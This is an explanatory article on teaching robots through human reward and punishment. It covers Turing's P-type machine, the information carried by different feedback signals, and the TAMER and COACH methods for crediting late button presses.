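# Training robots by human reward and punishment, and why the early stage is hard

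## What it means to train a robot by reward and punishment

Training a robot by reward and punishment teaches it a task without anyone writing out the steps. A person, the trainer, watches the robot act and signals which behaviour was good and which was bad, usually by pressing a button or speaking a word. A learning program turns those signals into numbers and adjusts the robot's behaviour so that it receives more good signals. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns from the consequences of its actions. When ACM, the computing society that gives the Turing Award, honoured Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton in March 2025, it noted that animal trainers have known about learning from reward for thousands of years. It traced the idea in computing to Alan Turing, and its general mathematical form to work that Barto and Sutton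 began in the early 1980s.

### The learning loop

Suppose a small wheeled robot must drive up to a box and stop just short of it. Its sensors measure the distance to the box, and this distance is the robot's state, meaning its situation as the software represents it. In each state the robot takes an action. In this simple example there are only two, rolling forward ten centimetres and stopping for good. The rule the robot uses to choose between them is called its policy. Each action leads to a new state and a reward, a number representing how good the result was. This repeats until the robot has stopped or hit the box, and the whole run is called an episode. Somebody then carries the robot back to the starting line, which is called the reset, and the next episode begins.

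Suppose the reward is +1 for stopping ten centimetres from the box, −1 for hitting it and 0 for everything else. A negative reward is a punishment. A robot that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to leave the starting line, because rolling forward pays 0 and so does staying put. The learner therefore has to count rewards that are still to come. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, separate reward, which is the short-term desirability of a state, from value, which is its long-term desirability. The usual way to get from one to the other is to add up the future rewards and shrink each one according to how far off it is:

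G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when γ is near 1, a distant reward counts almost as much as an immediate one. If γ is 0.9 and the robot already drives correctly, the ten-centimetre mark has a value of 1, because the robot stops there and collects the reward at once. The value is 0.9 at twenty centimetres, 0.81 at thirty, and about 0.66 at a starting line fifty centimetres away. Together these values form the value function, which rises towards the box, so a robot that had it would only need to move to where the value is higher.

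Suppose a beginner robot chooses each action by tossing a coin. To get from fifty centimetres to the ten-centimetre mark, it must toss "forward" four times in a row, which happens in one episode out of sixteen. At the mark it tosses again, and half the time it hits the box. So out of 32 episodes, on average, one succeeds, one ends in a collision and thirty end short of the mark with a reward of zero. The learner learns nothing from those thirty. Reward that comes only at rare events is called sparse reward, and trying actions whose results the learner does not yet know is called exploration. When the +1 does arrive, it follows five actions, and working out which of them earned it is called the credit assignment problem.

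The coin-tossing robot's value function is zero at every distance because its successes and collisions cancel out. The ten-centimetre mark is the only state where one action looks better than the other. Stopping there is worth 1, while the coin toss is worth 0 on average. The difference is the advantage of stopping. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average in that state. Knowledge of the task has to spread backwards from this one state to earlier ones. A real robot has far more states and actions, and it needs a reset for every episode.

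Training a robot by reward and punishment rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. A trainer can therefore convey what she knows about driving up to boxes only through that number.

### Reward from a program and reward from a person

The +1 and −1 above could be programmed reward, produced by a few lines of code that read the distance sensor. Human reward comes live from a trainer who watches and judges. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) argue for human reward mainly because nobody has to write a reward function. That function is easy to write for a box and a distance sensor, but many people who could judge whether a table is laid nicely could not turn their standard into code. A person can also judge behaviour that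 she could not produce herself. Knox and Stone give the example of piloting a helicopter, where a demonstration would need an expert but an opinion on the flying would not.

They also claimed that people who cannot program can teach, and tested this on two simulated tasks rather than on a robot. Nine people trained a program to play Tetris. Nineteen trained a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. The trainers watched a screen and pressed one key for good behavior and another for bad. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task did not know how to program. On the car task, the four without a background in computer science did as well as or marginally better than the other fifteen. Four people is a small group, though, and a simulated car, unlike a robot, never has to be returned to its starting position by hand. Results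 also varied with the trainer. Cars trained by the five best trainers consistently beat the programs that learned alone from a programmed reward, while cars trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than one of those programs.

In Tetris, human trainers were most useful at the start of learning. With their help, the program cleared about 66 lines per game by its third game. The best programs that learned alone eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games. A computer can play 500 games of Tetris overnight, but a robot has to be retrieved each time it fails, and a failure may destroy it. A quick start therefore matters more for a robot than a very high final score.

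Human reward also differs from programmed reward because it can reflect where a movement is leading. The program above scores only the event itself, so it gives 0 when the robot rolls forward from the starting line. A trainer who sees the same movement presses "good" because she can see where the robot is heading. She has already done the looking ahead that the discount factor and the value function are meant to do, so in its first second the robot gets a hint that the coin-tossing robot would have needed dozens of episodes to find. Knox and Stone built their learning program, TAMER, on this difference. It chooses actions for the trainer's immediate approval and doesn't use the discounted sum.

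Human reward is less reliable than a program's, which is the same for the same event every time. A person responds at least a fraction of a second late, and may look away or stop giving feedback because she is satisfied. She probably also raises her standards as the robot improves, so a movement that earned approval in the first ten minutes earns none in the second hour. Knox and Stone thought this likely but had not tested it in their experiments.

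### Turing's P-type machine

In 1948, Turing described what he called a P-type machine in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory in London. The machine's teacher had one input for pleasure and one for pain. Turing tried training such a machine with pencil and paper.

Turing's machine is always in one of N numbered situations. In each situation it performs a fixed action and then moves to one of two next situations. From situation s, the next situation is the remainder when either 2s or 2s + 1 is divided by N. Turing called these alternatives 0 and 1. A table, which he called the machine's character, records the choice for each situation, so it is roughly a policy. The entries open to teaching start out blank, or "uncertain". When the machine reaches a blank entry, it picks 0 or 1 at random, records the choice tentatively and acts on it. A pain stimulus cancels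 all the tentative entries in the table, and a pleasure stimulus makes them permanent. Turing suggested writing tentative entries in pencil and permanent ones in ink.

His small example has five situations. The machine shows the letter A in situations 1 and 4, B in situations 2 and 3, and C in situation 5. Pleasure and pain govern the choice in situations 1, 2 and 3. In situation 4 the choice depends on a "sense line", a plain signal of 0 or 1 that the teacher sets and that is neither a reward nor a punishment. (Situation 5 depends on a memory unit and does not come up.) A few of the digits in the printed version of Turing's run do not fit his own rule. Worked out by the rule, the run gives the same situations and the same letters as he printed:

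| Moment | Situation | Letter shown | What settles the next move | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | B | Blank entry; random digit 0 becomes a tentative entry | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | A | Blank entry; random digit 1 becomes a tentative entry | 3 |
| 3 to 7 | 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 | B, A, B, A, B | The two tentative entries | 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 |
| Pain | | | Both tentative entries become blank again | |
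| 8 | 1 | A | Blank entry; random digit 0 becomes a tentative entry | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | B | Blank entry; random digit 0 becomes a tentative entry | 4 |
| 10 and 11 | 4, 4 | A, A | Sense line at 1 | 4, 4 |
| 12 | 4 | A | Sense line at 0 | 3 |

Two random choices were enough to trap the machine in a cycle of BABA, and one pain stimulus got it out. But the stimulus erased both entries when changing either one would have broken the cycle, and it didn't indicate what to do instead. The machine had a one in four chance of drawing the same two digits again and returning to the cycle.

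A badly timed pleasure stimulus would have done more harm. Pressing "pleasure" during the cycle would have made both entries permanent, and in this machine pain erases only tentative entries. The machine would then have shown BABA for ever, whatever the teacher did, because neither situation 1 nor situation 3 depends on the sense line.

Turing then took a much larger P-type machine, with about a thousand situations and an external memory, and organised it into a universal machine, which can carry out any program that fits in its memory. He first let the machine run for a long time under continuous pain, which kept its teachable choices random, while he varied some of the sense lines. He used some thousands of moments of visible behaviour to work out which situation the machine was in at any time, and so reconstructed its whole table. He then decided on paper what each blank entry ought to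 be before he started teaching. To teach the machine, he let it wander at random and gave it pain for each wrong choice and pleasure for each right one. He recommended pain for irrelevant choices as well, so that the machine would not get stuck in a loop of situations that had nothing to do with the design.

Because the teacher responded to each choice as it came, a stimulus never had more than one tentative entry to act on, and the problem of credit assignment disappeared. The teacher could do this because he already knew the machine's internal workings and the full solution. Turing called the technique "perhaps a little disappointing" because it had too little in common with the way a child learns from a teacher. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, say more bluntly that the experiments failed as a search for teaching methods and that the method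 demanded considerable intelligence from the trainer. In their view, it lacked adjustable weights, numbers that training can change by small amounts, as in later neural networks. A P-type entry is either 0 or 1 and either tentative or permanent, with no values in between.

Turing started on methods closer to education but found the work "altogether too laborious at present". He proposed automating the teacher once electronic computers were running. The idea was to simulate the machine on a computer, program in definite "teaching policies" as well, leave the whole system to run, and then break in as a kind of "inspector of schools" to check its progress. He never did this. Copeland and Proudfoot write that by the time he had a real computer at Manchester, he had moved on to modelling biological growth.

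Half a century later, Rouly built P-type machines in software and in a small robot rodent, which had to find the charging station in a cage almost a metre across. *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* describes both versions. The pleasure signal was a programmed reward, triggered by a drop in a need such as hunger rather than by a person. Most of the 255 simulated mice with P-type controllers failed to learn how to survive. Three survived so long that Rouly had to end their runs, and their tables showed that they had learned to stay near the food and not to explore.

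### How little a reward can carry

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) returned to the subject and proposed building a program like a child's mind and educating it. The machine should be built so that events shortly before a punishment are unlikely to recur, and events that led up to a reward are more likely to. He added that this does not assume the machine has feelings. He reported teaching one such "child machine" a few things, but thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot identify the machine as a P-type.

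He also gave a reason why such teaching must be slow. If the teacher has no other way of communicating, then roughly speaking the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. His example is a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and who ends up very sore because every wrong guess earns a blow. A better learner can waste less of each signal and start out knowing more, but it still cannot get more information from a button press than the trainer put in.

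Turing proposed giving the machine other, "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to teach it to obey orders in a symbolic language, then send orders through those channels. He said this would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed. His 1948 machine already had one such channel, the sense line. In the run above, the teacher got the machine out of situation 4 by switching that line from 1 to 0, without any punishment. A trainer who takes the controls and steers a robot past a mistake is also using an unemotional channel.

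In the 1948 experiment, Turing succeeded by first learning what went on inside the machine. In the 1950 paper, he expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of this, a limitation that has affected every robot trainer since. A person training a robot with two buttons cannot do what Turing did in 1948, because she sees only the robot's behavior. She also has to carry the robot back to the starting line.

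The trainer's work is laborious because each reward carries little information, successes are rare, and resets are frequent. Training is also unstable. One wrong stimulus could ruin a P-type machine, and small adjustable steps have not removed the danger. Several of the Tetris programs that Knox and Stone reviewed reached a peak and then got worse with further learning, until they cleared less than half as many lines as at their peak. It is also an open question whether the robot needs the trainer less as it improves. Turing assumed it would, and planned to come back only as an inspector.

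## Choosing what the trainer signals

Before training starts, somebody has to decide what the trainer can signal. She could press one button for "good" and another for "bad", score finished attempts, choose between recordings, mark success at the end, tell the robot what to do next, or take the controls herself. These options differ in how much work they require of her and how much a learning program can learn from each.

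| Signal | What the trainer does | Skill and attention needed | What the learner gets | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad press during the action | Watches live and presses a key as the robot moves | Quick judgement and constant attention, but no ability to do the task | Whether recent actions were good, not what would have been better | She can see where a movement is leading but could not perform it |
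| Score per attempt | Watches a whole episode and gives it a number, say from 0 to 10 | A steady standard over hundreds of attempts, with no time pressure | How the attempt ranks against all the others | Attempts fail or succeed by degrees |
| Choice between two recordings | Watches both and picks the better one | Little skill and no time pressure, but two recordings for each answer | Which one is better, not by how much | Quality is easy to recognise and hard to put a number on |
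| Success mark | Marks the end of the episode as success or failure | A glance at the result | One yes or no for the whole episode | The robot succeeds about half the time, and any way of succeeding will do |
| Spoken advice | Names the next action | Knowing the right action, in time to say it | What to do in this state | The robot has a small number of actions with obvious names |
| Takeover | Steers the robot, then hands control back | Ability to operate the robot, and readiness to step in | Examples of better actions in the states where the robot goes wrong | She can fix the robot's mistakes, above all early in training |

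### The information in a success mark

The success mark asks least of the trainer. How much the learner can get from it depends on how often the robot succeeds. Information theory measures a signal in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If the robot succeeds with probability p, a success mark carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

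bits. Take a beginner that succeeds in 1% of its episodes. A success would be a great surprise, worth −log₂ 0.01, or 6.64 bits, but it comes once in a hundred episodes and so adds only 0.066 to the average. A failure is what everyone expected and is worth 0.0145 bits. Failures make up the other 99%, and they add 0.014. The total is 0.08 bits per episode.

| Success rate | Bits per success mark |
|---|---|
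| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |

A plain mark therefore carries the least information when the robot is a beginner or an expert. At a success rate of 1%, the trainer must watch about twelve episodes, and do twelve resets, to convey one bit. For the coin-tossing robot that stopped correctly once in 32 episodes, a mark would carry a little more, at 0.20 bits per episode. These figures are upper limits, like Turing's limit on what rewards and punishments can convey. Even at a 50% success rate, where a mark can carry a full bit, it refers to the episode as a whole and so doesn't help with the credit assignment problem.

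*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) reports a failure at the beginner's end of this curve. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, given only a success mark at the end of each episode, solved none of four simulated robot-arm tasks. Both started from scratch, while the other methods in the study started from ten demonstrations. The result is therefore evidence against using a success mark alone with a complete beginner, but not with a robot that demonstrations have already brought to a success rate of 50%, where the mark is most useful.

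### Judging the last action or naming the next one

A trainer who responds during the episode can give many signals per attempt. She can judge what the robot has just done, which is called evaluative advice, or suggest what it should do next, which is called informative advice. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared the two with twenty university students who had no experience of machine learning. Each student trained a simulated car on the same kind of two-hill task that Knox and Stone used.

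Ten students pressed a key to approve or disapprove of the car's last action, adding 1 to its reward or subtracting 1. The other ten pressed a key for left or right, and the car accelerated that way. Everyone first heard an explanation of the best solution. At each step they had half a second to respond, which they could lengthen or shorten. They stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired of training it.

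The students who named the next action were right almost twice as often as those who judged the last one, and they gave advice on more than twice as many steps. They also intervened on almost twice the share of steps where they could have, but with ten people in a group that difference could well be chance (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05. That threshold is exactly the p-value of one of their other results, so it is hard to give it much weight. The gap in accuracy is far too large for the choice of threshold to matter.

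Bignold and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from late signals. The right direction in this task seldom changes from one step to the next, so "left" is usually still correct when it arrives a step late. A late "bad" gets applied to a different action, because the learner's early choices are nearly random. The students' errors fit this explanation. Wrong instructions clustered in the middle of the valley, where the right direction changes, while wrong verdicts had no obvious pattern. Instructions do generally carry more information than verdicts, since naming one of n possible actions conveys up to log₂ n bits, or 3 bits for eight actions, while "good" or "bad" conveys at most one. But that doesn't explain the gap here, because the students had only two directions to choose from, so both groups conveyed at most one bit per key press.

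Informative advice was easy to give in the experiment because the students already knew the solution and needed only two keys to express it. All the advice went through a keyboard, so the study didn't test speech. Bignold and colleagues describe an earlier robot that learned a cleaning task from audiovisual advice about seven possible actions, which comes to at most 2.8 bits per instruction. Speech can work there because a person can name each action. The arm in Chisari's study changes its position, orientation and grip twenty times a second, which is too fast for anyone to put into words.

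### Showing instead of telling

A trainer who can't describe the right movement may still be able to make it. Chisari and colleagues measured how much it helps to let trainers do so. Their 12 participants, aged 24 to 32, had five minutes to get used to the controls. The tasks were closing a microwave door, pressing a button, lifting the lid off a saucepan and unplugging a charger. Every method began with ten demonstrations, followed by 100 episodes with a trainer, which took about twenty minutes.

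| Signal after the ten demonstrations | Microwave | Button | Saucepan lid | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 25% | 28% | 20% |
| Good and bad marks only | 81% | 41% | 42% | 32% |
| Takeovers only | 88% | 92% | 80% | 81% |
| Takeovers with good and bad marks | 92% | 94% | 91% | 90% |

Marks alone added 3 to 16 percentage points to what the demonstrations had achieved, and results on the saucepan lid varied widely between trainers. Takeovers made a much bigger difference, even though trainers with both signals available steered on only 14 to 21% of the steps and marked another 1 to 7% as bad. At twenty actions a second, a second of disapproval gives the learner twenty examples to ignore, while a second of steering gives it twenty examples of what to do at the point where it was going wrong.

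In this method, a bad mark only removes the marked actions from the training data. It doesn't push the robot away from them, so the study is a weak test of punishment. Chisari and colleagues blame the poor result partly on imprecise timing, which let bad actions into the data as good ones. They left the version trained on marks alone out of their tests on a physical arm because it had performed too poorly to be safe.

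Adding marks to takeovers still improved results by 2 to 11 points, and the less skilled trainers gained most. A trainer could press one button to keep the bad stretch of an episode out of the training data. This was useful when the arm had twisted into a position that a beginner could not steer out of, when it had knocked the object off the table and left nothing to correct, or when the trainer had lost concentration.

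### Voices, faces and brain signals

The trainer's hands may both be busy, or the trainer may not want to press buttons for an hour. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews the alternatives. Simple spoken words can replace the button. Tone of voice, facial expression and body language can convey approval unintentionally. Brain signals arise whether or not the trainer intends them.

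The most common brain signal for this purpose is the error-related potential, a pattern of electrical activity that follows when a person notices a mistake. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a dip in voltage 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. A classifier, a program trained to sort recordings into "error" and "no error", turns the pattern into a reward. In one study that Poole and Lee review, people watched two clips of a simulated robot and silently chose the better one. The computer then picked a clip at random. If it picked the one the person had not chosen, the person's brain was expected to produce the error signal. The classifier was right 67% of the time on average, compared with 73% in another study.

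These readings are poor, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. If both answers are equally likely and both kinds of mistake are equally common, a yes-or-no signal that is right with probability a carries 1 − H(a) bits, where H is the binary entropy function. That is 0.09 bits at 67% and 0.16 bits at 73%, against 1 bit for a button press that is always right. It takes about twelve readings of the weaker signal to match one perfect press. The same formula applies to facial expressions and tone of voice, given the error rates of their classifiers.

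A robot can still learn from such readings, because they take the trainer so little effort that she can supply a great many. Simulated robots trained on the 67% signal did only slightly worse than those trained on deliberate choices. There seems to be a minimum useful accuracy, though. In a simulated navigation task, brain signals sped up learning when the classifier was right more than 65% of the time, and results were worst near 60%. A later method improved on this by storing only confidently classified readings.

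More recent work trains robot arms, still in simulation. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained an arm to carry a can past obstacles, using brain recordings from 12 people. The reward combined one minus the estimated probability of an error signal with programmed rewards for events such as success and collisions. The arm often did about as well as one trained with a detailed hand-written reward, even though the classifier was barely better than chance for some people. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also found that an arm with seven joints learned faster with brain-based feedback than with sparse reward. But the recordings in Kim's study came from an existing dataset of people watching a different robot. Nobody was reacting to the arm as it learned, so the experiment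 doesn't show how well a person's attention and brain signals would hold up over a real training session.

### Scoring whole attempts

All the signals so far, apart from the success mark, require the trainer to keep up with the robot. A trainer who scores recordings can work at her own pace. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a teacher watched replays of whole episodes and rated each from 0 to 10. A reward model learned to assign higher total reward to episodes with higher scores, and the robot trained on the predicted reward.

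Scores are appealing because each one can be compared with every other. Three hundred scored episodes make 44,850 possible pairs, whereas 300 choices between two recordings give 300. The extra pairs do not get around Turing's limit. A score on an eleven-point scale carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, so 300 scores carry at most about 1,040 bits, however many pairs a program makes from them. That is still several times the 300 bits that 300 two-way choices can carry, provided the trainer uses the whole scale consistently.

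People don't score consistently, so Liu and colleagues trusted small differences in score less than large ones. Their program assigns 94% confidence that the higher-scored episode is better when two scores are one point apart, and 99% when they are five points apart. To help keep the trainer's standard from drifting, the interface shows four earlier episodes and their scores beside each new episode, and lets her revise old scores or skip an episode she can't judge.

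In simulation, with a program playing the teacher, training on scores matched or beat PEBBLE, an established method based on pairwise choices, on two walking tasks and two arm tasks. PEBBLE received more than three times as many pieces of feedback. But each PEBBLE comparison covered two clips of 50 time steps, while each score covered an episode that was usually 300 steps long, so three comparisons usually take as much watching as one score. Scoring therefore reduces the number of decisions the trainer makes, but not the viewing time.

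The test with people was small, and the paper gives the number of users as two in one place and four in another. The users trained a simulated arm to press a button, and about 300 scores were enough for a good policy.

### Choosing between recordings

Asking the trainer to pick the better of two recordings avoids the problem of a drifting scale. Comparisons also have a theoretical advantage. Suppose the trainer judges behaviour by a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the learner has to find the weights. Every signal rules out some weightings. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave fewer possible weightings than either demonstrations or corrections do. This is because a correction only shows that one path is better than another from the same starting position, and a demonstration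 only shows that a path is better than the alternatives from its starting position, while a comparison can rank any two paths, wherever they start.

The proof is consistent with Chisari's results, where corrections did so well. It concerns what the learner could find out from a complete set of each signal, and a trainer with only an hour gives a tiny part of such a set. The proof also concerns only what the trainer wants. A takeover also shows the robot the movements that achieve it, which are what a beginner robot lacks most.

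Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six signals under equal conditions: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A description assigned a value to a typical kind of situation and action. Across ten simulated environments, the two kinds of description generally did best, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward, with 10,000 items for each signal. To produce descriptions, it sorted thousands of situations into clusters and gave each cluster its average reward. No person could do this, so the ranking is a poor guide to which signal a human trainer should use.

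When one recording shows a fast attempt and the other a careful one, a person may have no clear answer to "which is better?" A program with access to the true reward doesn't have this difficulty. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let the trainer answer separately for each quality she cares about, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. The reward model takes the name of each quality as ordinary text and learns to score recordings on that quality. The policy then trains on recordings labelled with all their scores, and learns which actions go with high and low scores on each quality. To get good behaviour from the finished robot, the user asks it for high scores.

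They tested the method on a real arm with two cameras, with 20 attempts per method on each task:

| Method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into the right bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall choice per pair, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
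| One overall choice per pair, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

Asking trainers to pick an overall winner worked poorly in the toast task, where each recording could have a different flaw. In one, the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in the other it might use the spatula and drop the toast. The robot trained on these choices did worse than one that only imitated the demonstrations, even when trainers judged about five times as many pairs. Robots that learned from the success mark put the plates in the right places on the table but often dropped them there, because a dropped plate in the right place still counted as a success.

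The cube task favors Freeform Preference Learning. It was the only method that let the user ask for a particular one of the three bowls, so the others could hardly do better than chance. Without that task, Freeform Preference Learning still averages 73%, against 40% for the next best method.

Torne and colleagues also found that each judgement was about 1.85 times faster, because the trainer watches a pair once and answers several questions about it. For the toast, 295 pairs produced 1,477 judgements under 41 labels, or about five per pair. At that speed, she spends nearly three times as long on each pair as she would on a single choice.

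The feedback was freeform only in the toast task, where trainers invented their own qualities. The other three real tasks came with a fixed list. Even with a list, trainers changed what they focused on as the robot improved. In the early rounds of folding shorts, most judgements were about whether each fold happened. Once the folds were reliable, trainers turned to wrinkles and the alignment of the finished garment. This shift is consistent with the entropy calculation. When the robot makes the first fold every time, two recordings hardly differ on it, so a judgement about it carries almost no information, while wrinkles still vary between attempts.

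## Turning a late button press into a change of behaviour

When a trainer presses "good", the learning program receives a number and the time it arrived. It has to infer which action she was responding to, and then how her approval should change what the robot does next. Both steps involve guesswork, but the first, which depends on timing, is easier to quantify.

### Finding the action she meant

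A person needs time to see a movement, judge it and press a button. Knox and Stone assume that this takes at least 0.2 seconds, which fits laboratory measurements of how quickly people respond in visual searches. By the time the person presses the button, a fast robot may already be doing something else.

Their program TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, handles the problem by treating the delay as a probability distribution. For each recent action, it calculates the probability that the trainer was responding to that action, and this probability is the action's credit. If the press comes at time T and the action lasted from t₁ to t₂, then

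credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = T − t₂ to x = T − t₁

where f is the probability density of the delay. The credits of all the recent actions add up to 1.

Suppose the trainer presses +1 at 10.0 seconds, and her delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. She was responding to something the robot did between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. If the robot was turning until 9.35 seconds and rolling forward after that, the turn takes up 0.15 seconds of this 0.6-second window and gets a credit of 0.25. Rolling forward takes up the rest and gets 0.75. Anything the robot started after 9.8 seconds gets no credit, even if the robot is doing it when she presses.

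Slow tasks don't need this calculation. In Tetris, where the program placed less than one piece a second, Knox and Stone credited the whole press to the latest placement. Their simulated car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so no single action could get more than 37.5% of the credit. For a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, a window of 0.6 seconds covers about 18 decisions, and each gets about 5.5%. Spreading the credit this way does little harm while the robot keeps doing the same thing, but it causes errors when the robot's behaviour changes.

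Robots have delays of their own. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a robot that plays video games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. It took about 165 milliseconds to respond to a marker on the screen, roughly as long as a person takes, not counting the time a neural network would need to choose the action. Only part of this delay comes from the moving parts, but suppose a robot starts to move visibly 0.165 seconds after its program records a command. The trainer responds to what she sees, so her press at 10.0 seconds refers to commands recorded between 9.035 and 9.635 seconds. If the command to roll forward came at 9.35 seconds, the turn before it should get 0.525 of the credit and rolling forward 0.475. A program that doesn't correct for the robot's delay would give the turn 0.25 and rolling forward 0.75.

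The trainer's delay may also change during training. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites earlier work by the same researchers, which found that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. That work studied corrections rather than button presses, but if presses follow the same pattern, a delay distribution that fits the trainer in her first ten minutes will fit her less well as the robot improves.

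### TAMER: predicting the next press

Once the program has assigned the credit, it still needs a rule for how to use the +1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the best-known methods by where the press enters the learning program. In TAMER, human reward replaces the task's own reward. In COACH, it acts on the gradient, the direction in which the program adjusts its policy. In policy shaping, it acts on the policy itself.

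TAMER treats each press as a sample of a function in the trainer's head, which gives a reward for every action in every state. It builds an estimate of this function, written Ĥ(s, a) for action a in state s, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest version, with one adjustable number for each state and action, a press h leads to these steps:

1. Multiply the prediction for each recent action by its credit, and add up the results.
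2. Subtract this sum from h to get the error.
3. Change each prediction by step size × error × credit.
4. In the next state, take the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose all predictions start at 0 and the step size, which sets how far one press can move them, is 0.2. The +1 at 10.0 seconds gives an error of 1, so the prediction for turning rises to 0.2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.05 and the one for rolling forward rises to 0.2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.15.

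The predictions only need to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would. Knox and Stone point out that with small steps and short training, the predictions may never reach her true values.

Even a program that always takes the highest-ranked action will try new ones if the trainer punishes it. Each "bad" lowers the prediction for the current action, and once another action ranks higher, the robot tries that instead. TAMER changes nothing when the trainer doesn't press a button. This way of exploring works only if she knows which actions are good, so Knox and Stone recommend another way of choosing actions when she doesn't.

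### COACH: judging an action against the robot's habits

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built it on the idea that a trainer compares each action with what the robot usually does. A press is then an estimate of the action's advantage. COACH doesn't predict presses. It uses each one to adjust the policy directly:

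change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, α is the step size, f is the feedback and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The last term, the gradient, is the direction of change in θ that increases the action's probability fastest. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction and negative feedback moves it the opposite way.

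A robot might have two actions available in some state, "forward" and "stop". The policy stores a preference number for each action, and calculates the action's probability by raising e to the power of its preference and dividing by the total for both actions. With both preferences at 0, each action has a probability of 50%. The robot rolls forward and the trainer presses +1. The gradient is 0.5 for the forward preference and −0.5 for the stop preference, so with a step size of 0.2, the preferences become 0.1 and −0.1. The probability of rolling forward rises to 55%. A −1 would have lowered it to 45%.

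The same press changes a settled habit much less. If the robot already rolls forward 90% of the time, a −1 for doing so lowers that only to 89.6%. For their robot trials, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that adds α × f directly to the preference for the action taken, which would lower the probability to 88% in this example.

If feedback represents advantage, a trainer should judge the same action differently as the robot's behaviour changes. Suppose three ways of driving up to a box have values of 1, 2 and 3, and the robot always takes the worst. The middle one then has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1, so she should approve if the robot tries it. Once the robot always takes the best one, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1, so she should disapprove. The best action now has an advantage of zero, so she has no reason to keep pressing the button for it. In COACH, unlike in most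 methods, feedback should therefore decline as the robot learns, even if the trainer isn't tired. MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, provided the feedback matches the advantage. To ensure that match, the trainer would have to know the robot's policy, which she can only estimate by watching.

An experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, tested whether people do judge an action against past behaviour. Each participant trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing the green squares. The instructions described the dog as already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog went round it by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest path that avoided it. After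 every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock.

The dog was in fact following a script and could not learn. In the first two episodes it behaved as introduced, and in the third it always took the alright route. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback for the first step of that third episode:

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
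|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward a step when it was an improvement and punish the same step when it wasn't. The feedback after a bad start differed from the feedback in the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both), but MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part. A program like TAMER, which estimates one fixed reward for each action in each state, would have trouble with feedback that changes like this.

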